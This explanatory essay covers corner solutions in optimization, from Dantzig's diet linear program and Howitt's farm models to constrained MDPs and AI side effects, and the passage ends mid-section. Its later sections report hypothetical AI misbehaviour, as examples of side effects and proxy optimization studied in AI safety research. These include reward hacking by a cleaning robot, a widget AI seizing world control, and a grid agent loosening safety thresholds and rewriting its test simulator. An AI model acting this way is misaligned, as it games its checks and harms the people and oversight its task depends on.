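# Corner solutions, constraint engineering and side-effect avoidance

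## What an optimizer is given, and what it returns

Mathematical optimization is the search for the choice that makes some number, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Planners use it to schedule production, blend fuels and route deliveries. Whoever sets up the problem has to write down the objective and any limits the answer must respect, but people usually also care about quantities that appear in neither. Optimizers often return answers in which these unmentioned quantities take extreme values.

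Engineers dealt with this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to act. Operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics) and process control (the automatic running of plants such as refineries) have four standard remedies. Engineers can state the missing limit explicitly, subtract a penalty for the undesired quantity, restrict how far each step may move from a point they already understand, or look for answers that still work if the data contain errors. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed penalties on how much a learning agent changes the world around it. Whether the engineers' experience carries over to these agents depends on what went wrong in the earlier cases, which include a well-known attempt to plan a diet.

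### A diet as a linear program

The American mathematician George Dantzig (1914–2005) worked out linear programming and an algorithm for it, the simplex method, in 1947 while advising the US Air Force. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024) describes linear programming as the optimization of a linear function subject to finitely many linear constraints. "Linear" means that each quantity contributes in fixed proportion and the contributions add up. For example, two slices of bread add twice as many calories to a meal as one, whatever else the meal contains.

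In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length.

His model had the usual parts. The decision variables are the quantities the optimizer is free to set, in this case the daily amount of each of more than 500 foods. The constraints are the conditions an answer must meet: a limit of 1,500 calories, the nutritional requirements, and no negative amounts of anything. Every menu that meets all the constraints belongs to the feasible set. As for the objective, earlier diet models had minimized cost, and Dantzig did not care about cost. He wanted to feel full. After some thought he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of the water in it.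 Writing x for the amount of a food, the problem is roughly:

maximize the sum of (weight per unit − water per unit) · x over all foods

subject to: total calories ≤ 1,500; each nutrient ≥ its required amount; every x ≥ 0

The person wants fullness, but the optimizer optimizes dry weight, which serves as a proxy objective, a number that stands in for what the person wants.

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a search for the cheapest year's diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. No exact method existed, so he eliminated foods by hand and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards had nine clerks with desk calculators solve the problem with the same data, as the first large test of the simplex method for linear programming. After about 120 man-days they found the true optimum,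 $39.69, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's figure. Wallingford and Masters (2025) note that the problem has been widely used in research and teaching.

A modern solver can find Stigler's optimal diet in milliseconds. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a software tutorial, runs his data and prints a result that shows what an optimum tends to look like. The diet contains only five of the 77 foods: wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. It meets five of the nine requirements (calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C) exactly, and constraints met exactly are called active. The other four have slack. For example, the diet contains 147 grams of protein against a required 70, and 60 milligrams of iron against 12. Five nutrients are at their minimum and 72 foods are at zero, which makes 77 active limits for 77 variables, enough to fix the value of every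 variable. The diet is therefore a corner solution, and any linear problem of this kind has at least one optimum at a corner.

Stigler knew that his diets ignored taste. Low-cost diets designed by professional dieticians cost two or three times as much as his, and he attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He wrote of his own menus that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Dantzig, however, planned to follow his own diet. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy because he believed models were for other people to follow.

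### Vinegar, bouillon, bran, molasses

On the first evening, Dantzig read the optimal menu to his wife, Anne, over the telephone. She thought it was a bit weird but conceivable until he came to the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source had listed vinegar as a very weak acid with a water content of zero, so every pound of it counted as a pound of filling food. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

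The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped the cubes at three a day. By his account, that is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

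The next menu called for two pounds of bran a day. Anne would allow only a couple of cupfuls, so Dantzig put an upper bound on bran as well. The following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Anne then lost patience, borrowed some good ideas from the menus and put Dantzig on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

The recalled amounts vary. Dantzig told the interviewer Irv Lustig, in *George Dantzig*, that he remembered "a couple of gallons" of vinegar and a cap of two cubes. The smaller figure for vinegar is easier to believe. Real vinegar has a little under 200 calories a litre, so 500 gallons would exceed the 1,500-calorie limit some two hundred times over, while a couple of gallons would come close to it, though the calorie entry may have been wrong too. A textbook chapter, *Optimized Diet*, describes the story's truth only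 as "not entirely out of the question." The quantities matter less here than the causes, which Dantzig described specifically.

### Three faults that need different repairs

People usually draw a single lesson from the story. Conversable Economist says that computers solve the problem as stated, so an incomplete statement can produce ridiculous results. *Optimized Diet* says that real problems are hard to capture in mathematics. Both are right, but they combine three separate faults, and fixing any one of them would not have helped with the other two.

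Vinegar was on the menu because one entry in the data table was wrong. The objective and the constraints were the ones Dantzig intended. Vinegar is nearly all water, so with the correct entry its score would have been close to zero and it would have dropped out of the menu without a new constraint. Even one bad entry among 500 foods is a risk, because maximization selects for high scores and an upward error inflates a food's score. Robust optimization addresses this fault by requiring a solution to hold up across a range of possible data values. Dantzig never took such errors as a reason to give up. When Lustig asked him for the most invalid criticism of optimization, he named the complaint that it is a waste of time when nobody knows the exact inputs. He also thought that everyone should be working on planning under uncertainty.

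The numbers in the table could all have been correct, and the linear program would still have chosen 200 bouillon cubes, because nothing in it limited salt. The doctor's answer explains the omission. Nutritional tables are written for people, who stop when food tastes too salty, so the tables never needed to include a limit that a linear program would need. *Optimized Diet* contains a milder case, a small problem in which a restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes at the lowest cost. The optimum includes 290 grams of pickled cucumber per dish, because the cucumbers are unsaleable stock from the cellar, priced at almost nothing, and the model has no upper limit on them.

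Adding more nutrients to a diet model's constraints controls only the nutrients added. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes least-cost diets that exceeded the upper limit for manganese and fell short on copper. An optimal solution satisfies every constraint in its model, so the model cannot have enforced the manganese limit or the copper minimum.

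The molasses is different because by then somebody had noticed the trouble and set a limit on bran. The limit removed the bran, but it applied to only that food, and the trouble lay in something that bran and molasses have in common. (Dantzig guessed that their nutritional contents were quite similar.) The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* has an example small enough to follow by hand. Three foods must supply at least 2,000 calories as cheaply as possible, with at most 10 servings of each. Bread is the cheapest source of calories, then milk, then corn. The optimum takes 10 servings of bread, 10 of milk, and 1.94 of corn to make up the remaining calories. Raising the caps on bread and milk to 11 removes the corn, which was included only because the lower caps kept the two cheaper foods from supplying all the calories.

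Dantzig's menus followed the same pattern, with 500 foods to go through, one per day. A limit on the property that the foods share would cover all of them at once, if someone can identify that property. For bouillon it was easily identified as salt, so it is a little odd that Dantzig capped the cubes instead. That left every other salty food on the list without a limit.

The objective itself was arguably also at fault. Two pounds of bran are presumably not twice as filling as one, and a linear objective cannot represent that. When Dantzig first presented his work in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear." According to Cottle, John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that one can use the model if an application satisfies its axioms, and otherwise not. How full Dantzig felt probably did not satisfy them. But a better measure of fullness would still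 have given the solver no information about salt.

### The same parts in an agent that learns

Dantzig's program picked one list of amounts and stopped. The AI systems that raise the same problem today act repeatedly, and many learn how to act through reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the diet problem's terms, total reward is the objective and the policy replaces the decision variables.

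A penalty is an amount that designers subtract from the objective to discourage something. In reinforcement learning, it is a negative reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Designers can then collect human judgments of the agent's behaviour, fit a reward model that predicts the score a person would give, and train the agent on those predictions. A reward model is also a proxy objective, but designers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand.

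In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard description of the problem of unmentioned quantities for such agents. They imagine a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and that the robot's principal (the person it works for) did not want. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. This is the bouillon fault, because the objective leaves out the vase just as the diet problem left out salt.

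The obvious repair is to give the robot negative reward for breaking the vase, but the paper explains why that may not be enough. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. This is a worse form of Dantzig's problem with molasses, since he at least had a complete list of his 500 foods.

Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general treatment. They thought the designer should have formalized something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment." An operations researcher would recognize this as a constrained optimization problem, except for the words "common-sense." They thought a general treatment was possible for two reasons. Side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Disruptions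 should also be bad on average, because the present state of a place may already reflect what people want. The second reason is plausible for an office that people have arranged to suit themselves, but the present state also includes the mess on the floor, which the robot is there to change.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges earlier work on side effects. It cites Stuart Armstrong's informal discussion of "low impact agents" in 2012 and a call, then more than twenty years old, for ways to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, mainly for classical planning programs. The paper's own contribution was to pose the problem for systems that learn and to suggest experiments. In one, an agent in a toy world moves a block past obstacles that change every episode and must avoid damaging them without being told to.

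The paper separates side effects from reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, because its success normally rises with the amount it uses, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. The second case resembles the vinegar because a high score rests on a false reading, but the robot creates that reading by its own actions, whereas the false entry for vinegar was in the table before the 701 ran and anyone could have found it by checking.

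Amodei and colleagues also point out that a system which only makes recommendations has less room to do harm than one that controls things directly. Dantzig's computer only recommended menus, and Anne heard them before she cooked anything, so the worst he had to taste was one cup of brine. In the vase example, no one reviews the robot's plan before the robot carries it out.

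## When the best point is a corner and when it lies inside

### Why linear problems have optima at corners

Stigler's cheapest diet used only five of the 77 foods on his list, and no other set of prices would have called for more than nine. The reason is the fundamental theorem of linear programming. If a linear program has an optimum, and its feasible set has at least one corner, then some corner is optimal. (When no variable may be negative, as with amounts of food, a nonempty feasible set always has a corner.)

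Suppose an optimal point is not a corner. Then it lies in the middle of some straight segment inside the feasible set. Along a straight line, a linear objective rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. It cannot rise in either direction from an optimal point, so it must stay the same. The point can therefore move along the line and remain optimal until a constraint that had slack becomes active. Each such move removes one direction of movement, and when none is left the point is an optimal corner.

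When two corners tie for the best value, every point on the segment between them is also optimal. A linear program can therefore have optima that are not corners, but the simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it will return one of the two tied corners.

In a linear model, a corner needs one active constraint per variable. Each variable at zero supplies one, and the other constraints have to supply the rest, so a corner has no more nonzero variables than it has other active constraints. This limits how varied the answer can be. Stigler's diet problem had nine nutritional requirements, so a corner could include at most nine foods, and adding another 500 foods to his list would not have raised that maximum.

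### Convex objectives and bang-bang control

This can also happen when the objective is not linear. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never higher than the same mixture of their two values, so its graph curves upward like a bowl. By a result named after the German mathematician Heinz Bauer, a continuous convex function on a compact convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. In finite-dimensional problems, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own edge. A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and an extreme point is one that does not lie between two others in the set. The extreme points of a square are its four corners, and those of a disc are all the points on its rim.

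In finite dimensions, the reason is nearly the same as before. Every point of the set is a mixture of extreme points, and the function's value there is at most the weighted average of its values at those extreme points. At least one of them therefore does as well or better. In economic terms, convexity means increasing returns. If each additional unit of a product earns more than the last, a factory does best by concentrating production.

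Whether the best point is a corner can depend on whether one maximizes or minimizes. *Subunit Functions*, a software tutorial from Operations Research Models and Methods, minimizes and maximizes the same function of three variables. The search for a minimum ends inside the allowed range, with no variable at a bound. The search for a maximum ends at the corner (−5, −5, 5) from one random starting point and at (5, 5, −5) from another. The second corner has the higher value, but confirming that it is the best would require checking every corner. Three variables with upper and lower bounds give eight corners, while thirty give more than a billion. Linear programs are easier to check because a corner that is better than all its neighbours is the best one overall.

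Corner solutions also appear in control theory, where the optimizer chooses a setting at every moment instead of a single list of amounts. For example, a driver who must cover a fixed stretch of road in the least time, starting and finishing at rest, does best by accelerating fully up to some switching point and braking fully after it. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

In an optimal control problem, the best control u at each moment maximizes an expression (the Hamiltonian) that combines the immediate gain with the value of the control's effect on the future. If u enters this expression linearly, appearing only as s · u, where s is a number that changes over time, then u should be at its upper bound whenever s is positive and at its lower bound whenever s is negative. If s stays at exactly zero for a while, this rule does not determine u, and an intermediate setting can be optimal during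 that stretch.

If the driver also dislikes violent driving and assigns it a penalty of (r/2) · u², the expression becomes s · u − (r/2) · u², which is largest at u = s/r, unless that lies beyond a bound. The driver eases off gradually as s shrinks, and a larger r makes the trip gentler. A penalty that grows faster than the control can move the optimum off the limits.

### A farm that grows two crops

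Agricultural economists encountered the difference between corner and interior solutions because their linear models kept predicting farms unlike any real ones. Richard Howitt's *Positive Mathematical Programming* (1991) illustrates the problem with a five-acre farm, where farmers plant three acres of wheat and two of oats although wheat is more profitable.

Suppose, for illustration, that wheat returns $100 an acre after costs and oats $60. The linear model is:

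maximize 100 · wheat + 60 · oats

subject to: wheat + oats ≤ 5; wheat ≥ 0; oats ≥ 0

Apart from the rule that acreage can't be negative, there is only one constraint, so some optimum contains only one crop. Here that optimum is five acres of wheat, which would return $500, compared with $420 for what the farmers actually plant. It would stay the same if oats returned anywhere from $60 to $99 an acre, but at $101 it would change to five acres of oats.

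Economists call this overspecialization. Howitt attributes it to the same limit as in the diet problem. A corner solution can include no more crops than there are binding constraints, and farmers grow more than that. Adding geographic detail does not necessarily help. Howitt cites a 1978 national model with 103 producing regions, whose builders still complained that regions tended towards a single commodity.

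Modellers had usually responded by adding constraints that capped each crop near its observed acreage or required fixed crop rotations. Capping wheat at three acres gives the right result in the example, but the cap then largely determines that result. Oats could rise from $60 to $99 and the answer would still be three acres of wheat. Howitt objected that conclusions about policy would depend on limits chosen to suit one base year. He also doubted that most of the limits were real. Land is limited, and so is irrigation water in some regions, but running out of labour or planting the same crop too often only raises a farmer's costs, through overtime pay or more disease.

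Howitt's alternative was to let the cost of a crop rise with the area planted. Costs might rise because the best land goes first, because managers and machines have limited capacity, or because farmers dislike the risk of relying on one crop. Few analysts have data on any of these, so Howitt infers the missing cost from what farmers do. He calls the method "positive" because it describes behaviour instead of recommending it.

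The calculation begins with the linear model and caps each crop at slightly more than its observed acreage (3 acres for wheat and 2 for oats). Wheat reaches its cap, and oats take the remaining land. Each constraint has a shadow price, the gain in the objective from relaxing it by one unit. Another acre of land would go to oats, so the shadow price of land is $60. Raising the wheat cap by an acre would replace an acre of oats with wheat, for a gain of $40.

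Real farmers have no such cap, and yet they stop at three acres. Howitt's explanation is that the third acre of wheat must cost $40 more than the average acre. If the extra cost rises in a straight line, its slope is twice the $40 divided by the three acres, or about 26.67, and the starting return must be $40 higher than the average to keep the average at $100. The return on the next bit of wheat is therefore:

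140 − 26.67 · (acres of wheat)

At three acres of wheat, the marginal profit from wheat is $60 an acre, the same as for oats, so the farmer has no reason to shift land either way. The caps are no longer needed, because planting all five acres with wheat would now earn only about $367, while the observed mix still earns $420. This is an interior solution, an optimum where a variable lies between its limits because gains and costs balance. The farm still uses all its land, so the land constraint stays active, but neither crop is at zero.

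| Return on oats, per acre | Wheat in the linear model, acres | Wheat with rising costs, acres |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 5 | 3.0 |
| $70 | 5 | 2.6 |
| $99 | 5 | 1.5 |
| $101 | 0 | 1.5 |

Rising costs allow an interior solution but do not guarantee one. If oats returned less than about $7 an acre, even the fifth acre of wheat would earn more than an acre of oats, and the farm would grow only wheat. If oats returned more than $140 an acre, it would grow only oats.

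The method became popular because it reproduced real farm data. According to Howitt, five earlier models of whole farm sectors had missed actual production and acreage by 7 to 14 percent, and one of them matched its base year exactly after other economists rebuilt it with this method. An exact match is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the procedure sets the costs to produce that match.

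Heckelei and Wolff (2003), in *Estimation of constrained optimisation models for agricultural supply analysis*, criticized the first step, which in the example values land at $60 from the average return on oats alone. If oats also become more costly as their area grows, the last acre of oats earns less than the average, so land is worth less than $60 and the $40 gap for wheat is wrong too. More years of data would not correct this, because each year's data would go through the same faulty step. Heckelei and Wolff proposed skipping it and estimating the shadow price and the cost curve together, from the conditions that the final model must satisfy at its optimum. In simulations with three crops and known true costs, their estimates had almost no bias once there were 20 observations.

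A second objection is that one year's planting shows how many acres farmers chose to plant, but not how they would respond to a new price. Suppose the return on wheat were 90 − 10 · (acres of wheat). It would still be $60 at three acres, but if the return on oats rose to $70, farmers would cut wheat to two acres instead of 2.6. Howitt's line matches the recorded average return, but it relies on the $60 land value and on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. *Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches* (Heckelei, Britz and Zhang, 2012) found that most later applications avoided arbitrary slopes by taking estimates of supply response from outside the model. Few estimated the slopes from several years of observations, probably because doing so was still technically hard.

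They found less progress in explaining what the cost curve represents. If costs rise because the additional land is poor, for example, the additional acres may need more fertilizer than the average acre. A model that then calculates pollution from average fertilizer use contradicts its own cost curve. This seems to me the more serious problem for anyone using such a model to judge a new policy, because fitting a curve to the acreage doesn't show whether poor soil, scarce machinery or fear of risk kept the farmer from planting more wheat.

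### The sprinter and the marathon runner

You can tell a corner optimum from an interior one by pushing the variable to its limit and checking whether the objective would still improve if the limit moved. The chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad (2025), in *Self-optimizing control Theory*, illustrates this test with two runners who each want to minimize their total time and control only the power they put in.

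A sprinter over 100 metres should run at maximum power. More power would always help, so the limit is an active constraint, and Skogestad says of how to run the race, "no thinking required." A runner who starts a 40-kilometre race at maximum power will be exhausted long before the end. Over that distance, total time falls as power increases, reaches a minimum inside the range, and then rises. The slope is zero at that minimum, whereas the sprinter's time is still falling at maximum power.

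The marathon runner's problem is harder because no limit marks the right level of effort, and that level changes with hills and wind. Skogestad warns against trying to hold the objective, here the finishing time, at its best value. A target time below the true minimum is impossible, and a target above it can only be met by running badly. Ideally, the runner would keep the slope of finishing time against effort at zero, but runners usually cannot measure that slope. Skogestad suggests holding heart rate constant instead, with occasional adjustments.

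A combination of measurements can do better. In Skogestad's example, each additional degree of uphill slope raises the best heart rate by 0.25 beats per minute and lowers the best speed by 0.2 metres per second. The best value of heart rate plus 1.25 times speed is therefore the same on any slope, so the runner can hold that sum constant without knowing how steep the hill is. But finding the 1.25 requires a model of how the optimum changes with slope, which the sprinter doesn't need.

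Small mistakes also do less harm at an interior optimum, where the objective is nearly flat. On Howitt's farm, with the illustrative returns, planting 3.1 acres of wheat instead of 3 costs about 13 cents. In the linear version, moving a tenth of an acre from wheat to oats costs $4.

### An agent's policy as a linear program

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning agent's task is a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The reward and the probabilities of moving to each new state depend on the current state and action. With finitely many states and actions, this task can be written as a linear program, like the farm plan, even though the agent makes many decisions and each one affects the situations it will meet later.

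Choosing the right variables is the key step. *Linear Programming Methods*, a set of lecture notes from 2009, uses variables that measure how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there.

 Write ρ(s, a) for that frequency, with later steps counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and ν(s) for the probability of starting in state s. The problem in *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), restated for rewards instead of costs, is:

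maximize the sum of r(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all states and actions

subject to, for every state s: Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ν(s) + γ · Σ p(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′); every ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here r is the reward, p(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. Each equation requires the time spent in a state to equal the time from starting there plus the time from arriving there. Any frequencies that satisfy the equations correspond to a policy. The policy's probability of choosing an action in a state is the frequency of that action in the state divided by the total for the state.

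The counting argument from Stigler's diet also applies to policies. There is one equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive frequencies as there are states. If every state has some chance of being the starting point, every state also needs at least one positive frequency. Each state therefore has exactly one, so the policy at a corner always takes the same action in a given state. Such policies are called deterministic, and every deterministic policy is a corner. An agent that maximizes expected total reward therefore never needs to randomize.

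There can be a great many corners. For tasks of fixed length, *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an exact count under a regularity condition. With ten states, three actions in each and four decisions in a row, the count is about 12 billion billion. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the environment as fixing the set of possible frequencies, and each reward function as a linear function on that set. Rewriting the reward therefore changes which corner is best, but not how many corners there are or where they lie.

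A corner in this space need not look extreme to an observer. The program is linear in the frequencies, but the reward can depend on the action in any way. If the marathon runner chooses from a list of power levels, the best policy may be to choose a moderate level every time, and that policy is a corner. Likewise, if "three acres of wheat and two of oats" is one of the available actions, with its own return, an agent can choose it every time. The theorem rules out any need to mix actions, but whether the chosen action pushes something in the world to its limit depends on the reward.

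The agent may need to randomize if it must also keep some expected total, such as fuel use, below a limit. This total is another linear function of the frequencies, so the limit adds one row to the program and cuts off part of the feasible set, which creates new corners. With K such limits, a corner has at most K more positive frequencies than visited states. Each visited state needs at least one, so the agent needs to randomize in at most K states.

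This result is well established. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run average rewards when every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the matching bound for discounted rewards, which is at most K more actions than a deterministic policy uses. Eitan Altman's Routledge book on constrained processes covers both cases. Only binding constraints matter. For average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) refines the result by showing that if the binding constraints span r dimensions, a mixture of at most r + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

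In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) give an example simple enough to check by hand. An agent should reach a goal as often as possible, but it must also visit a required place with probability at least 0.9. Half the time, it starts where it can do both by waiting until it has visited the required place and then going to the goal. The other half, it starts where it must permanently choose one or the other.

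In that second position, always choosing the required place satisfies the constraint with room to spare, but the agent then reaches the goal only half the time overall. Always choosing the goal violates the constraint. The best policy picks the required place with probability 0.8 and the goal with probability 0.2. The required visit then happens with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, exactly the limit, and the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. One constraint has produced one randomized choice. (Their agent also has to remember whether it has already made the required visit, which the basic linear program handles only after someone adds that memory to the state.)

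Such a mixture does not have to be random when the task goes on indefinitely. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* also proves that, for average rewards with a single constraint, a round-robin policy, which rotates between actions on a schedule, is optimal.

As on the farm, a curved objective moves the optimum inside. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) considers objectives that depend nonlinearly on the frequencies. One example is entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its time over states and actions, which designers reward to encourage exploration. Entropy is concave (it curves downward), so a mixture of policies can score higher than any of the policies in it. The paper also notes that this analysis is limited for large learned systems, because a neural network's parameters determine the frequencies in a highly irregular way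 and training improves the parameters in small local steps. Training may therefore stop at a policy that is not the best corner, or not a corner at all.

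## Why quantities left out of the objective are pushed to their limits

On Howitt's farm, rising costs kept both wheat and oats above zero because both crops earned money in the objective, so growing more of one meant less income from the other. The farm might also have a pond that the family likes but nobody put in the model. If draining it would free half an acre for wheat, the objective would count the income from that wheat but give no value to keeping any of the pond.

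In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Lanier's Edge talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

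Russell gave no proof, and the word "often" covers a good deal. His claim follows if four things are true:

1. The unmentioned quantity competes with a mentioned one for some resource, such as land, money or time.
2. More of the mentioned quantity always counts as better.
3. The search is thorough, so it finds any improvement that exists.
4. Nothing else protects the unmentioned quantity.

When all four conditions hold, draining a little more of the pond frees land for wheat, which raises the objective. A thorough search will keep finding such improvements until the pond is empty. Even one cent's worth of extra wheat is enough to favor more draining, because the pond has no weight in the objective.

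### Quantities that do not compete

If the pond lies on bare rock where nothing will grow, the farm earns the same at every water level, and the level the algorithm chooses depends on how it breaks ties.

In a simple example, a linear program maximizes x, where x and y can each be anything from 0 to 10. The objective doesn't include y, so every point with x = 10 is optimal, whatever the value of y. These points form the optimal face, which here is one side of a square. The simplex method stops at corners, so it returns an extreme value of y, either 0 or 10, even though y has no effect on the objective.

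Interior-point methods instead approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible set. Güler and colleagues explain in *Degeneracy in interior point methods* that many of them converge to the analytic centre of the optimal face, the point where the product of the distances to the limits is largest. In this example, that point is y = 5. The software company Gurobi similarly says in *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP* that when several corners are optimal, its own interior-point solver gives an answer strictly between them.

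The analytic centre depends on how the model is written, so it may not be a safer way to break ties. Listing the limit y ≤ 10 twice moves the centre from 5 to about 3.3 without changing the allowed choices. A solver may also add a final step called crossover, which moves the solution from the optimal face to a corner, according to a reply in *Interior point and dual simplex gave different results* (2019), a thread on an IBM forum.

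A tiny change to the objective can also break a tie. If each unit of y added a millionth of a cent to the objective, the only optimum would be y = 10, and every exact method would return it. A more capable system can probably find more of these small gains. Just before his remark about extreme values, Russell argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources, because they help with whatever task it has (reproduced by AI Impacts in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). Almost everything people value takes up space, energy or money, so few quantities would be unrelated to the objective of a system that could use all three.

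Some quantities left out of the objective rise along with the goal. A farmer who plants clover to feed cattle also gets more bees, so a plan that maximizes clover greatly benefits the bees. But such a quantity keeps rising as long as the goal does, which is welcome only if people want as much of it as possible. They don't want that much salt, which rose along with the dry weight of Dantzig's bouillon cubes.

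### Goals that can be met

Diminishing returns would not save the pond, because they only balance the quantities in the objective against one another. Draining the pond still pays as long as the last half acre of wheat earns something, even if it earns less than the first.

The second premise fails only if the objective stops rising, for example because the designer asks for a fixed amount. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that makes widgets. It can make 10 conventionally, 15 by working efficiently, 30 with new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and devoting it to widget production. An AI that maximizes widgets would choose the last plan, while one that aims for 15 would seem to have no reason to do anything drastic.

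The trouble is that production varies by chance. If the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected score is:

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Working efficiently brings the second term to zero. After that, the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance, which it might do by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might get in the way. A quantity left out of the objective can therefore go to an extreme even when the target is modest.

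An agent with a modest target, such as making 15 widgets, can still gain by controlling the world to make its output more reliable, but the pressure to do so is much weaker than when it is told to make as many as possible. Suppose it loses points equal to the square of its distance from the target. If efficient production averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2, the expected score is −4, and perfect control of the world would raise it by only 4 points. A designer could outweigh that gain with a fairly small penalty for interfering with other people, whereas no fixed penalty outweighs an unlimited gain. The designer could also give full marks for anything from 10 to 20 widgets. If production follows a bell curve, the efficient plan already lands in that range almost 99 percent of the time, which leaves about one percentage point to gain. If it always landed there, the efficient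 plan and perfect control would score the same.

### Searches that stop early

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that harm of this kind takes competence. They describe an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the code keeps passing, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would hardly get a single change to the code accepted.

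Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be better than either none or too much, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent's objective is λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a set of simple, harmless policies, so λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. However little information about people's preferences the designer can convey, the agent can do better than the harmless policies alone with some proxy and some λ above zero. The proof requires that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

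The law guarantees that a good setting exists, but it doesn't tell the designer how to find one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimization of a proxy will become harmful. If that is right, stopping early is a sound idea, but designers have to guess when to stop or watch what happens to the things the proxy omits.

### Protection from outside the objective

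The pond would also survive if the model had a minimum water level, if the law forbade draining it, or if the farm had no pump. Lanier argued similarly that the dangerous part of a killer drone is the actuator (whatever lets a program act on the physical world), and that policy should start there. An optimizer can't push a quantity it has no way to affect, even indirectly. But each of these protections covers only what somebody thought of. A radiotherapy plan that limits the dose to a list of organs doesn't limit the dose to the tissue between them.

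An unprotected quantity still stops falling at its natural minimum. The family may regret an empty pond but can live with it, whereas a town with no drinking water would be much worse. The harm an extreme value does therefore depends on where the extreme lies, which matters a great deal in the best-known mathematical version of Russell's claim.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and the state s lists their levels. The model has these parts:

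- The true value U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of what is available.
- Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ.
- The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only J attributes, where J is less than L, and that rises with each of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually through possible states, and in the end the proxy gets as high as it can, or grows without limit.

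The model includes all four premises. C rises with every attribute, so all the attributes compete with one another. This excludes cases without competition, such as the pond on bare rock and the bees in the clover. The proxy always rises with more of what it measures, the robot's search is complete, and only the minimums protect any attribute. Rohin Shah welcomed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter as a formalization of several ideas about AI risk, and listed Russell's remark first.

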